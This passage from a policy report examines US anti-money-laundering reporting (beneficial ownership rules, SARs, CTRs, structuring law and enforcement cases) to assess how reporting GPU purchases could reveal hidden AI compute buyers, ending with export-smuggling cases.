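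### Companies without a record of their owners

A tax number works well for linking two purchases by one company, but it doesn't help link purchases by two companies that belong to one person, because each company has its own number. A register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control companies, would make the missing link to Dogwood easy to find.

The United States began to build a registry of company owners but has since given most of it up. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required certain companies to tell FinCEN who owned or substantially controlled them, and FinCEN started collecting the information in early 2024. Lawsuits soon interrupted the collection. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted all US companies and US persons, or about 99% of the entities previously required to report, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026).

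Investigators had barely begun to use the register. FinCEN had given six federal law enforcement agencies pilot access, and three of them later left the pilot. The agencies' searches fell sharply in October 2024, before the exemption, and generally stayed low through March 2026. FinCEN attributed the decline to the lawsuits, changes in the program and the exemption. The register's brief use therefore provides little evidence of how well it would have worked with complete records.

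FinCEN made the exemption permanent in a final rule issued on August 11, 2026, which took effect when it was published three days later (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). FinCEN will also delete the information that US persons had already supplied (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the duty burdened millions of law-abiding business owners and that ending it would not compromise national security. Some foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. But a company formed in the United States does not have to report its owners to FinCEN, even if they live abroad, so the register would not connect Dogwood to Alder.

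Banks still collect some of this information. The 2016 Customer Due Diligence Rule requires them to identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts and verify who they are. Until this year, they had to repeat the check whenever the same company opened another account. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order issued on February 13, lifted that requirement. On November 17, FinCEN proposed to write the change into the rule.

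The proposal is open for comment until January 19, 2027, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Because the February order already applies, adopting the proposal would change little about how often banks check. It would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number for a beneficial owner, and confirm that they may ask about immigration status. WilmerHale, a law firm, sees little value in collecting the same facts each time the same customer opens an account. That seems right when the owners haven't changed, but when they had, the bank used to find out when the customer opened a new account.

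For GPU sales, the loss of the register matters much more than the change at banks. A bank's ownership records stay at the bank, so a program that compared thousands of sales could not consult them. An investigator who already suspected Dogwood could use the paying account in the sale record to try to get the owner's name from the bank. However, FinCEN's 314(a) program, one of the quicker ways to ask banks for help, is for locating the accounts of people who may be involved in terrorism or money laundering, and buying many GPUs is not in itself either of those.

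A GPU rule could instead require each buyer to name its beneficial owners on the sale record. If Alder and Dogwood gave the same name, the program could link them at once. But if Dogwood named a straw buyer as its owner, the seller would have no federal register of US companies to check that name against.

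## Reports based on suspicion

A program that matches sale records won't find Dogwood's owner if she hides behind a straw buyer, but a salesperson who deals with the straw buyer might notice something odd. Banks could at first report this kind of observation by ticking a "suspicious" box on the CTR or sending their regulator a referral form. In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require a separate report, and the SAR replaced both the box and the form.

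### From alert to report

A SAR depends mostly on judgement, but it also has a floor of $5,000 for banks and $2,000 for money services businesses, such as firms that cash checks or send money abroad. Above that floor, according to GAO, an institution must file if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise that it does
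- the customer is trying to evade a Bank Secrecy Act requirement, such as the CTR
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation
- somebody is using the bank to commit a crime

"Reason to suspect" means a bank can break the rule by overlooking something it should have noticed. The rule covers wires and checks as well as cash, so a bank could file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on a payment for GPUs.

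Banks vary in how they organise the work, but the restaurant manager's $6,000 deposits on Monday and Tuesday might lead to a SAR as follows. Software that looks for cash deposits spread over several days raises an alert, and an analyst opens the account history. If the restaurant has deposited about $6,000 every weekday for years, the analyst closes the alert. But perhaps it usually deposits $12,000 on Mondays, and the teller remembers that this week the manager put half the cash back in his bag when she asked for identification. Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that some customers do this. The analyst now has reason to suspect structuring, and the $12,000 total is above the SAR floor.

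The bank has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts behind the report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect at first. The analyst enters the names and accounts, marks the type of activity, and writes a narrative of what happened and why it seemed suspicious. The bank must not tell the manager about the report, and federal law protects the bank if he finds out and sues. If the deposits continue, the bank can file again.

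A bank can use a SAR to report a pattern that the CTR's aggregation rule misses, because the legal definition of structuring covers any amount, over any number of days and institutions. But a bank can't see deposits at other banks unless they share information. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 counterterrorism law, lets registered institutions share it when they suspect money laundering or terrorism. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), more than 7,200 institutions had registered, but filers mentioned such sharing in only about 65,000 SARs that year, 1.4% of the total.

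### Millions of suspicions

Institutions filed about 4.7 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2024, or 12,870 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). The ten largest filers produced about 45% of them. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) attributes 2.6 million to banks and other depository institutions. Most of the rest came from other financial businesses. The total rose to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, when institutions also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs).

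Structuring is one of the most common subjects of SARs. Institutions reported more than 900,000 structuring activities each year from 2019 to 2023, though in fewer SARs, since one SAR can list several activities. Some of these activities concerned requirements other than the CTR. In fiscal 2023, more than 575,000 SARs, about one in eight, described attempts to avoid a CTR. The CTR has created a large share of the suspicious behaviour that banks report, because it gives customers a threshold to avoid.

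Many law enforcement officials told GAO that criminals who change their behaviour to avoid CTRs become easier to detect in other ways. Figures from the IRS's criminal investigators give some support to this view. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with a report under the Bank Secrecy Act. Of those, 89.3% began with a SAR and 9.2% with a CTR. Since institutions file more than four times as many CTRs as SARs, each SAR was roughly 40 times as likely as a CTR to start an investigation. The comparison is rough because some cases start from reports that institutions filed in earlier years. A GPU regulator who wanted leads, rather than a database to search, might therefore get more from suspicion reports than from reports on every large sale.

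### When banks report too much

A bank may face a large fine for failing to report a launderer, but if it reports an innocent restaurant, it usually faces only paperwork. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models the effects of this difference mathematically. In the model, a bank decides whether to examine a transaction and whether to report it. The government learns only whether the bank reported it, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. If the government later proves that an unreported transaction was money laundering, it fines the bank.

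Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering and that the bank's check gives the right answer 90% of the time. The check will flag 90 of the laundering transactions and 90 of the 900 innocent ones. If the bank reports only those 180 transactions, half of its reports concern laundering, compared with about 1.2% of the unreported transactions, so an investigator can use the reports to decide where to look. If the bank reports all 1,000, only 10% of the reports concern laundering, and the investigator can do no better with them than by choosing transactions at random.

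Once it has examined a transaction, the bank reports it if

*c* < *q* × *I* × *F*

where *c* is the cost of filing, *q* is the probability that the transaction is laundering, *I* is the chance that the government will discover laundering that the bank did not report, and *F* is the fine. Let *c* be $50 and *I* be 10%. For a transaction that looks innocent, *q* is 1.2%. With a fine of $10,000, silence costs the bank about $12 on average, so it doesn't file. With a fine of $100,000, silence costs about $122, so it does. The switch comes at $41,000. Above that, the bank reports everything, and the government is no better informed than if it received no reports at all, though the bank has spent money on checks and paperwork. If the fine is too small, on the other hand, the bank has no reason to examine transactions in the first place.

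Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, to discourage banks from filing needless ones. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate more and a bank that stayed silent would already be more likely to be caught. A regulator very worried about hidden AI projects might be tempted to do the opposite and set very large fines for GPU sellers.

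The US figures that Takáts collected fit the model. Fines rose, particularly after the USA PATRIOT Act, and banks filed more reports, but the number of money laundering prosecutions fell. This evidence is suggestive at best, since prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons. The model also treats a report as a yes or no, whereas a suspicious activity report includes a narrative that can help an investigator distinguish a strong suspicion from a weak one.

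Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that had an anti-money-laundering inspection with changes at banks that did not. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, which also predicts that moderate pressure will help, but it is difficult to know how much pressure is too much.

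In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators tried to reduce one kind of needless report. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a bank does not have to file a SAR merely because a customer's transactions are at or near $10,000. It must also have some reason to think the customer is trying to avoid a CTR. The bank does not have to record why it decided not to file, or carry out a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued. The guidance does not change the law.

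Banks had often been more cautious than the law required. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), many believed that regulators expected a SAR whenever a customer's cash transactions fitted a certain pattern, so they reported restaurants and small businesses that had ordinary reasons for making several deposits. Some of these customers may have lost their accounts as the reports accumulated. In the model's terms, FinCEN's guidance lowers the expected penalty for not reporting weak evidence. But Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) warns that examiners may still challenge a bank's decision not to file, so some of the pressure to over-report remains. The 4.8 million SARs of fiscal 2025 can't be used to judge whether the guidance worked, because FinCEN issued it nine days after that year ended.

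An order for 990 GPUs, just below a reporting threshold of 1,000, would also be weak evidence on its own. But a server builder might receive only a few dozen orders of that size in a year and could look into each one, which a bank with thousands of cash customers can't do.

### What a chip seller might notice

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) already gives sellers 11 warning signs that a customer may be diverting advanced chips to China or another restricted destination. One is a buyer with a residential address who wants more chips than a person could use at home. Others are a company with little or no online presence, an end user whose address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company, and an unknown installation site. Another is a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers.

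BIS advises sellers to find out when a new customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. It also advises them to ask the data center for a written statement and, ideally, to visit it or send an independent auditor. It recommends extra scrutiny for data centers of 10 megawatts or more. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would run roughly 8,000 H100s, or fewer if the figure includes cooling.

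Several of the signs apply to customers both inside and outside the United States. Dogwood might well match two or three of them if it were a new company with a virtual office and no website. But one sign is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US restrictions began, which must be true of many honest AI companies. A seller who reported every such customer would repeat the banks' mistake with deposits near $10,000.

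A bank can accept a suspicious deposit and report it, but a chip seller must not go ahead with a sale if it knows the buyer is about to break the export rules, and it must not deliberately avoid finding out. The guidance does not require the seller to report the customer to BIS, so the next seller the customer tries may get no warning.

BIS can also learn about suspicious purchases from the buyer's bank. In 2022 it joined FinCEN in asking banks to watch for payments linked to evasion of the export controls on Russia and Belarus, and in November 2023 the two agencies extended this to evasion anywhere in the world. They asked banks to include a key term in SARs about such payments so that investigators could find them. FinCEN counted about 250 SARs linked to the 2023 notice in fiscal 2024, or roughly one in every 19,000 SARs filed that year. Those 250 could concern any controlled goods, so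 probably only some involved chips, though banks may have filed other relevant SARs without the key term.

A bank usually sees who paid whom and how much, but not what was bought or where it was shipped. If a two-month-old consulting firm with no staff wired $6 million to a server builder, its bank might well find the payment unusual for that customer and file a SAR. The same payment from an established software company would probably attract no attention. A US buyer that acquires GPUs for domestic use breaks no export rule, however many it buys, so banks have no reason under these notices to report the purchases.

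### Proposals to make computing companies report

Buying GPUs, unlike structuring, is generally legal, so a seller would need to know what to treat as suspicious. Under Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal for cloud companies, the government would describe "high-risk" profiles, and a company would have to report any customer who matched one. Possible criteria include strong ties to a country of concern, an unclear source of funding, and a request for far more computing power than developers typically use for the most advanced models. The company would still have to judge which ties were strong, but it would know what the government was worried about.

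The checks would apply once a customer approached a set amount of total computation, which a cloud company can work out from its bills. The company would verify the customer's identity, directors and beneficial owners, and ask what the computing power was for. It could then watch for changes in use, such as when a customer that had said it would only run existing models seemed to be training a new one. Egan and Heim think a company could often infer this from the number of chip-hours and how the GPUs were connected, without looking at the customer's data. A hardware seller sees only the order, though a large purchase of fast networking equipment alongside the GPUs would be a useful clue.

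Egan and Heim expect some customers to split a project among cloud companies, and want the companies to share information so they can detect this. Antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what the law allows. GPU sellers would face the same problem, since they have no equivalent of section 314(b), which lets banks share information with each other.

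In December 2024, a Senate bill proposed to cover chip sellers directly. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created a Commerce Department office to set know-your-customer standards for companies that sold advanced chips or cloud computing to foreign persons. Sellers would have had to record each customer's name, its beneficial owners and where it would use the product. The standards would also have covered how to identify and report customers or transactions that could threaten national security. These reports would have been close to SARs, but Congress did not pass the bill.

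The bill would have left a large gap even if it had passed. It defined a US person to include any entity organised under US law, so Dogwood would have counted as one even if its owner lived abroad. These standards would not have required a seller to ask who owned Dogwood, so a foreign buyer could have avoided the check by first setting up a US company. A bill meant to reveal domestic stockpiles would have to cover domestic customers too.

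### Would a seller report its own customer?

A bank loses little by filing a SAR because the customer doesn't know about it and the bank usually keeps the account, at least for a while. A GPU reseller may have much more at stake in a single sale.

Suppose a reseller has a $6 million order for 200 H100s at $30,000 each, on which it would make a profit of $600,000. The buyer seems suspicious, but the reseller thinks there is a one-in-five chance of losing the sale if it reports the buyer. The expected cost of a report is therefore $120,000, compared with $50 for the bank in the earlier example. Assume again that there is a 50% chance that a suspicious customer is guilty and a 10% chance that the government finds out. The bank would report such a customer if the fine for not reporting was above $1,000, but the reseller would do so only if the fine was above $2.4 million.

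A fine that large would bring back the problem of crying wolf. Reporting an ordinary university would rarely lose the reseller a sale, so it would again cost about $50 in paperwork. With a fine of $2.4 million, not reporting the university would cost about $2,900 on average, even if there were only a 1.2% chance that it was a front. The reseller would therefore report every customer, but with a smaller fine it would not report the ones the regulator most wanted to know about.

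The regulator could reduce this conflict by keeping reports secret, as SARs are, and letting the sale go ahead. If resellers were confident that a report would not affect the sale, a modest fine for not reporting would be enough. They would lose that confidence if the regulator regularly blocked deliveries after receiving reports. The regulator might do better to let the GPUs arrive and inspect them at the address in the sale record, unless it was worried about them leaving the country.

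Fines also matter only if somebody checks compliance. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce bank reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reporting. The Italian study similarly found that inspections made a difference at banks, which already had supervisors and legal duties to report. A GPU reseller with no supervisor or legal duty to report would probably report less.

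Ordinary businesses can manage the simpler duty of reporting large cash payments. They filed about 420,400 of these reports in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN, though that count leaves out any they should have filed but didn't. A shop can tell whether a customer has paid more than $10,000 in cash, but deciding whether the customer is a front for someone else is much harder, particularly for an online graphics card retailer that knows little more than a name, a card number and an address.

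A server builder is better placed to notice that a buyer's story doesn't fit, because it may discuss power and cooling with the buyer, deliver to the data center and provide support for years. Relatively few companies build large AI servers, so a regulator could realistically inspect them. Hidden buyers would then have a reason to turn to small resellers, where the regulator would have less oversight. Some sellers might also be part of the scheme, as prosecutors have alleged in smuggling cases, and would not report it.

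For small sellers, a report based on quantity would probably work better than a general duty to report suspicious purchases. The form could include an optional box for anything that seemed wrong, as Form 8300 does. A retailer who noticed that five customers had given the same phone number could then report that without having to work out what it meant.

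## How people split cash deposits, and how the law responded

Buyers can avoid a quantity-based report by keeping each purchase below the threshold. Bank customers have had a similar threshold for cash since 1972. In the 1980s, some drug traffickers with large amounts of cash avoided CTRs by hiring couriers, whom investigators nicknamed smurfs, to make deposits of less than $10,000 at many banks. A crew with $450,000 could deposit all of it in 50 visits of $9,000 each.

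It was unclear at first whether the couriers were breaking the law. The duty to file a CTR fell on banks, and a bank that had taken in only $9,000 did not have to file one. Some federal courts upheld convictions of customers for causing banks to fail to file reports. Others decided that customers who had only split their cash had committed no crime.

Congress made structuring a separate offence in October 1986. The ban now appears in the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, section 5324 of title 31. A person may not, for the purpose of evading a report, cause a bank to omit the report or file a false one, or split transactions at "one or more" institutions. It is also a crime to attempt to split transactions or to help someone else do so. The ban therefore covers a courier who spreads cash over ten banks, which the 1987 aggregation rule does not.

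The maximum sentence is five years, or ten if the offender was also breaking another law or the splitting was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. In 2001 Congress extended the ban to cover splitting payments to avoid the cash reports that shops and other ordinary businesses file.

### A blackjack debt in Reno

On October 20, 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report it, as would a bank. He then bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each from different local banks. Ratzlaf knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them, but he said he hadn't known that avoiding them was illegal.

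Appeals courts had long agreed that not knowing structuring was illegal was no defence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived chapter of its manual for prosecutors, identifies a 1993 decision as the first to depart from that view. In January 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court (1994) ruled for Ratzlaf by five votes to four. The penalty clause then in force applied only to people who broke the law "willfully", and the majority took this to mean that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew structuring was unlawful.

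Congress undid the ruling that September. It gave structuring a separate penalty clause that doesn't contain the word "willfully".

Prosecutors now have to prove that a person split transactions, knew that banks had to report cash above $10,000, and intended to prevent the report, according to TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the inspector general who audits the IRS. They do not have to prove that the person knew splitting was a crime, or that the money came from crime. The restaurant manager with two $6,000 deposits is innocent if he was just banking each day's takings, but his bank statement would look the same if he had split the money to prevent a report.

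Intent would be at least as hard to prove for GPUs. Honest buyers may order in stages as funding arrives, as a data center gets more power, or as the seller receives stock.

### A report with the wrong name on it

The ban on structuring applies to customers, but banks' own failures have also let some very large sums escape proper reporting. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included money laundering and failing to file accurate CTRs. It and its parent company agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

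The U.S. Department of Justice's charges against TD Bank's parent company, *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), describe a launderer who hardly needed to split his cash deposits. Da Ying Sze moved more than $470 million through the bank, occasionally depositing over $1 million in cash in a day. He used accounts in the names of other people and shell companies, and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards so they would keep processing his transactions. On July 21, 2020, he made a $372,000 cash transaction at a branch in midtown New York while the account holder sat in the background, and another for $290,000 at a different branch.

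The bank filed a CTR for the $372,000, but it listed the shell companies and their nominal owners as conducting the transaction and left David out. The bank's system filled in the account holder's details automatically, and employees regularly named nobody else. Between June 2019 and February 2021, the bank left David off 564 CTRs covering $412.9 million, an average of about $730,000 each, and only 20 reports contained any sign of him.

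The bank had filed the reports, and the transactions were so large that adding them up hardly mattered. The failure was in identifying David. An investigator who searched FinCEN's database for his name would have missed almost all of the reports, and nobody could have used them to total the transactions he conducted.

Many employees had noticed David. One asked how his group's purchases of bank checks, more than $1 million in a day, were "not money laundering", and a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Some sent internal warnings to the compliance department, which was understaffed and had a backlog. In August 2020 a manager there approved a procedure for telling branches they didn't need to send further warnings about certain customers, including David's group, unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several employees took this to mean the bank was comfortable with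 the activity. The bank eventually filed SARs on the group, but they left out David and covered only about 70% of the suspicious activity.

TD Bank also failed to act on connections it already knew about. Another group moved about $123 million through at least five shell companies, which the bank knew were connected because the same people could sign for their accounts. The GPU program described earlier would look for this kind of link. The bank filed no SAR until law enforcement contacted it, after the accounts had been open for over 13 months. It had earlier switched off a monitoring rule for large cash deposits by businesses. That rule would have raised about 161 alerts on the group's main account.

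A GPU seller's software would probably fill in the customer's name automatically too. If the form had no separate fields for who placed the order and who would use the GPUs, the seller could report every large sale on time and still record only the front company.

### Reports that a computer never sent

Commonwealth Bank of Australia's failure was in filing reports. Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more within 10 business days. In May 2012, Commonwealth Bank introduced machines that counted cash deposits and credited them immediately. The bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018) explains what went wrong and includes a statement of facts agreed with AUSTRAC, the agency that receives the reports.

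The bank's reporting software found cash deposits by searching for two transaction codes. That November, the bank introduced a third code for some deposits, to remove an error message that customers saw in online banking. Nobody added the new code to the search, so for almost three years the software missed every deposit that carried it.

The bank filed 53,506 reports late as a result. These covered about 95% of the reportable deposits at the machines during that period, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment, *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018). The deposits reported late were worth A$624.7 million, or about A$11,700 each. About A$17.5 million of this was connected with money laundering syndicates that the federal police were investigating or prosecuting. The court ordered the bank to pay A$700 million for the late reports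 and its other breaches.

AUSTRAC found the gap by comparing two kinds of report. In August 2015 the bank mentioned two large cash deposits in a suspicion report, and AUSTRAC could not find threshold reports for either. The bank investigated and found the other missing reports. A missing report is hard to notice without some other record of the same transaction. A GPU regulator could have the same problem if it relied only on sellers' reports.

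The machines also made it harder to identify depositors and detect splitting, because anyone with a card could deposit cash anonymously, at any hour and at hundreds of locations. Because of a separate data error, the software that looked for unusual patterns did not always work properly on 778,370 accounts. The bank repeatedly failed to report obvious structuring that it had already spotted. On 40 occasions, staff did not report possible laundering or structuring on time because they misunderstood the law. The bank had reported similar activity on the same account in the previous three months, and they did not realize that the law required a new report each time.

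Commonwealth Bank eventually limited cash deposits as well as reporting them. In November 2017 it capped deposits to personal accounts at A$20,000 a day, but only for deposits made with its own cards, and it did not limit how many cards people could use. In April 2018 it replaced this cap with a daily limit of A$10,000 per account, with higher limits for some business customers. The new limit applied however many cards people used, but they could still spread cash across several accounts.

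### People who split lawful money

Not everyone who splits a deposit is hiding a crime. Bank representatives told GAO that some customers who split or cancel a deposit when a teller asks for identification just seem uncomfortable giving personal details. An employee depositing a company's cash may refuse to give his own details, or leave. These interviews don't show how common the behaviour is.

If a customer splits a $12,000 deposit to keep his address out of a CTR, the bank may have to file a SAR, which also contains personal information. He may also have committed a federal crime, even if he learned of the reporting threshold only minutes earlier.

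For years the IRS took money from people suspected of structuring, often without charging them with a crime. It used civil forfeiture, in which the government brings a case against the property and does not have to convict the owner. The Institute for Justice, a legal advocacy group that opposes the practice, obtained IRS data showing that the agency seized more than $242 million in over 2,500 structuring cases from 2005 to 2012.

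TIGTA reviewed a random sample of 306 of the 431 investigations from fiscal 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had made civil seizures mainly for structuring. It had enough information to classify 278 of them. In 252, or 91%, it found no evidence that the money came from crime or was involved in any illegal activity apart from the alleged structuring. Investigators found tax violations in 21 of the 252. The government kept $17.1 million in the other 231.

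The sample does not show that nine out of ten people who split deposits have lawful money, because it excluded criminal forfeitures, which may have involved more serious offenders. Investigators also chose these cases, and some federal prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" seizures that they could settle with little work. State and local agencies that helped with a case could ask for a share of the proceeds, which gave them a reason to pursue money that was easy to take.

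The review is stronger evidence about how the government treated the owners. Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of deposits or withdrawals to justify a seizure. They usually interviewed the owner later on the day of the seizure, before he knew the money was gone, and used his answers to establish knowledge and intent. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic defence or explanation, but in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners took her case as far as a judge's ruling, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

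Richard Weber, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, responded that his staff had never violated the structuring laws, which do not distinguish between legal and illegal money (Accounting Today, *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*).

That accurately describes the offence, but TIGTA complained that the seizure program, which was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, had mostly been used against ordinary businesses.

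In October 2014 the IRS stopped pursuing lawfully earned money over structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The number of investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015.

Congress turned most of this policy into law in July 2019 with the Taxpayer First Act. The IRS may now seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner split it to conceal another crime. Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* explains that the IRS must also notify the owner within 30 days and that the owner is entitled to a hearing. The restriction applies only to the IRS, and structuring lawful money remains a crime.

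A ban on splitting GPU orders could cause similar harm if officials acted on purchase patterns alone. A startup that bought 900 GPUs in March and another 900 in June might have been avoiding a threshold of 1,000, or it might have been waiting for its investors' next payment. If officials seized the hardware before asking for an explanation, the company might go out of business before it could give one.

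### Does the line teach evasion or expose it?

A reporting threshold may itself prompt people to evade it. Ratzlaf started buying small checks only after he heard about the reports, and some customers split their deposits as soon as a teller asks for identification.

Many law enforcement officials took a more favourable view, telling GAO that avoiding CTRs makes criminals easier to detect. A trafficker could deposit $90,000 all at once, but he needs at least ten deposits to keep each below $10,000, and each adds to the record that his bank's software searches. He knows the $10,000 threshold but not what pattern will set off an alert, because banks keep those settings confidential. Law enforcement agencies accessed the resulting structuring SARs through FinCEN's portal more than 450,000 times a year from fiscal 2019 to 2022.

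According to a 2015 news story in Lincoln Daily News, splitting deposits often backfires. One of its examples was the Warner brothers, sons of a former senior official at FIFA, football's world governing body. In 2011 the brothers and their associates went to banks in Las Vegas, Miami and New York and paid in a total of over $600,000 in cash. No deposit exceeded $10,000, so they must have made more than 60. Both brothers pleaded guilty and helped prosecutors investigate corruption at FIFA. Banks aren't allowed to disclose whether they have filed a report, so it isn't known whether one led investigators to the brothers.

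The number of structuring reports can't settle the argument either, because banks report only the splitting they notice. For example, 900,000 reported instances in a year would mean that banks missed 100,000 if they catch 90% of all splitting, or 8.1 million if they catch 10%.

Criminals can also get around the threshold without splitting deposits, by mixing their cash with the takings of a real restaurant or concert venue, which has an ordinary reason to make large deposits. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a study of what launderers did when the pandemic closed such businesses, describes this as a way to avoid the tedium of structuring and says that banks are good at detecting structuring. If so, the threshold may catch careless or inexperienced people while those with access to a suitable business deposit large sums openly. The bank would still file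 CTRs, but they would look much like the millions it files on honest businesses.

The officials' argument is most convincing when someone deposits cash repeatedly at the same bank, because the bank can see the whole pattern. It is weaker when the deposits are spread across banks. It would be weaker still for GPUs, since a buyer could get 5,000 of them by placing one order of under 1,000 with each of six sellers. Unless someone combined the sellers' records, a threshold of 1,000 would give the buyer a reason to split the purchase without making the splitting easier to notice.

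### Measuring the deposits just below the line

Researchers can look for evasion by counting transactions of each size, a method called bunching estimation that doesn't require identifying anybody. If a threshold changes people's behaviour, there should be unusually many transactions just below it and unusually few just above. Suppose a bank receives about 1,000 cash deposits in every $500 band between $7,000 and $13,000, but 1,600 between $9,500 and $10,000 and only 500 in the next band up. The counts in the other bands suggest that the $10,000 threshold accounts for about 600 of the deposits just below it.

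People also like round numbers, and a deposit of exactly $10,000 does not require a CTR, so some of the excess might exist even without the reporting rule. A researcher can check this by repeating the calculation at other round amounts where no reporting requirement begins.

Some cryptocurrency exchanges carry out extra checks on transactions above a certain size. Nershi (2025) used bunching estimation in *How strong are international standards in practice?* and found that customers adjusted the size of their transactions to avoid these checks. She tested Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions in dollars, euros and yen at exchanges with such thresholds. Four of the six cryptocurrency-currency pairs showed a statistically significant excess of transactions just below the threshold, compared with two of twelve tests at placebo thresholds.

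This is good evidence that some people respond to a threshold, but weak evidence of how many would do so with cash. Changing the size of a cryptocurrency transaction takes a few keystrokes, whereas splitting a cash deposit usually means another trip or another courier. The excess also isn't enough to establish why people stayed below the threshold, since some may have been laundering money and others may have wanted privacy or less paperwork.

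CTRs are poorly suited to measuring an excess of deposits just below $10,000 because they leave out ordinary transactions of $10,000 or less. A researcher would need the banks' own records of those smaller deposits. Most CTRs are for amounts not far above the threshold, though, which shows that many people make no effort to stay below it.

Even complete records from every bank would give only a partial count of split deposits. The test can detect a group of customers who each deposit $9,900, but it misses someone who spreads $30,000 over ten deposits of about $3,000, because none of those deposits is just below the threshold.

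## How restricted GPUs have been bought through front companies and straw buyers

The United States has no reporting threshold for domestic GPU purchases, so researchers can't count orders placed just below one. The best evidence of how hidden buyers get GPUs comes from criminal cases over exports to China. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced GPUs there. Prosecutors say several groups avoided applying for one by ordering through companies that concealed the real customer.

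EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five of these cases. Some have pleaded guilty, and in one case a court excluded key evidence. The guilty pleas are much stronger evidence than the charges, which are only allegations.

### A realty company in Tampa

Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their company in Tampa, Florida, Janford Realtor, to buy NVIDIA GPUs and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors allege that the group exported 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The group had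 received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

Brian Raymond, also a defendant, supplied GPUs through his Alabama electronics company. The indictment describes the company as a distributor licensed to sell NVIDIA GPUs, according to Fortune (2025).

The buyer's name would have made a report on these sales look odd. The US attorney in Tampa, Greg Kehoe, asked why a realty company was sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand (FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*). But the quantities were too small to trigger a report at a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents. By TPP, Janford's 400 A100s equal about 127 H100s. Adding the two stopped shipments brings the total to only about 260, assuming eight H100s in each supercomputer.

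A lower threshold might not have helped either. The group also placed orders through a second US company, which would have divided the total between two buyers. And if prosecutors are right about Raymond, the person who would have filed the reports was part of the conspiracy.

### A shell company in Houston

The evidence is firmer in the case of Hao Global, because the company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 GPUs from the computer maker Lenovo, according to The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business that used his plea agreement and other court documents. Lenovo says he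 falsified his identity and paperwork, and the court documents don't indicate that it took part in the scheme.

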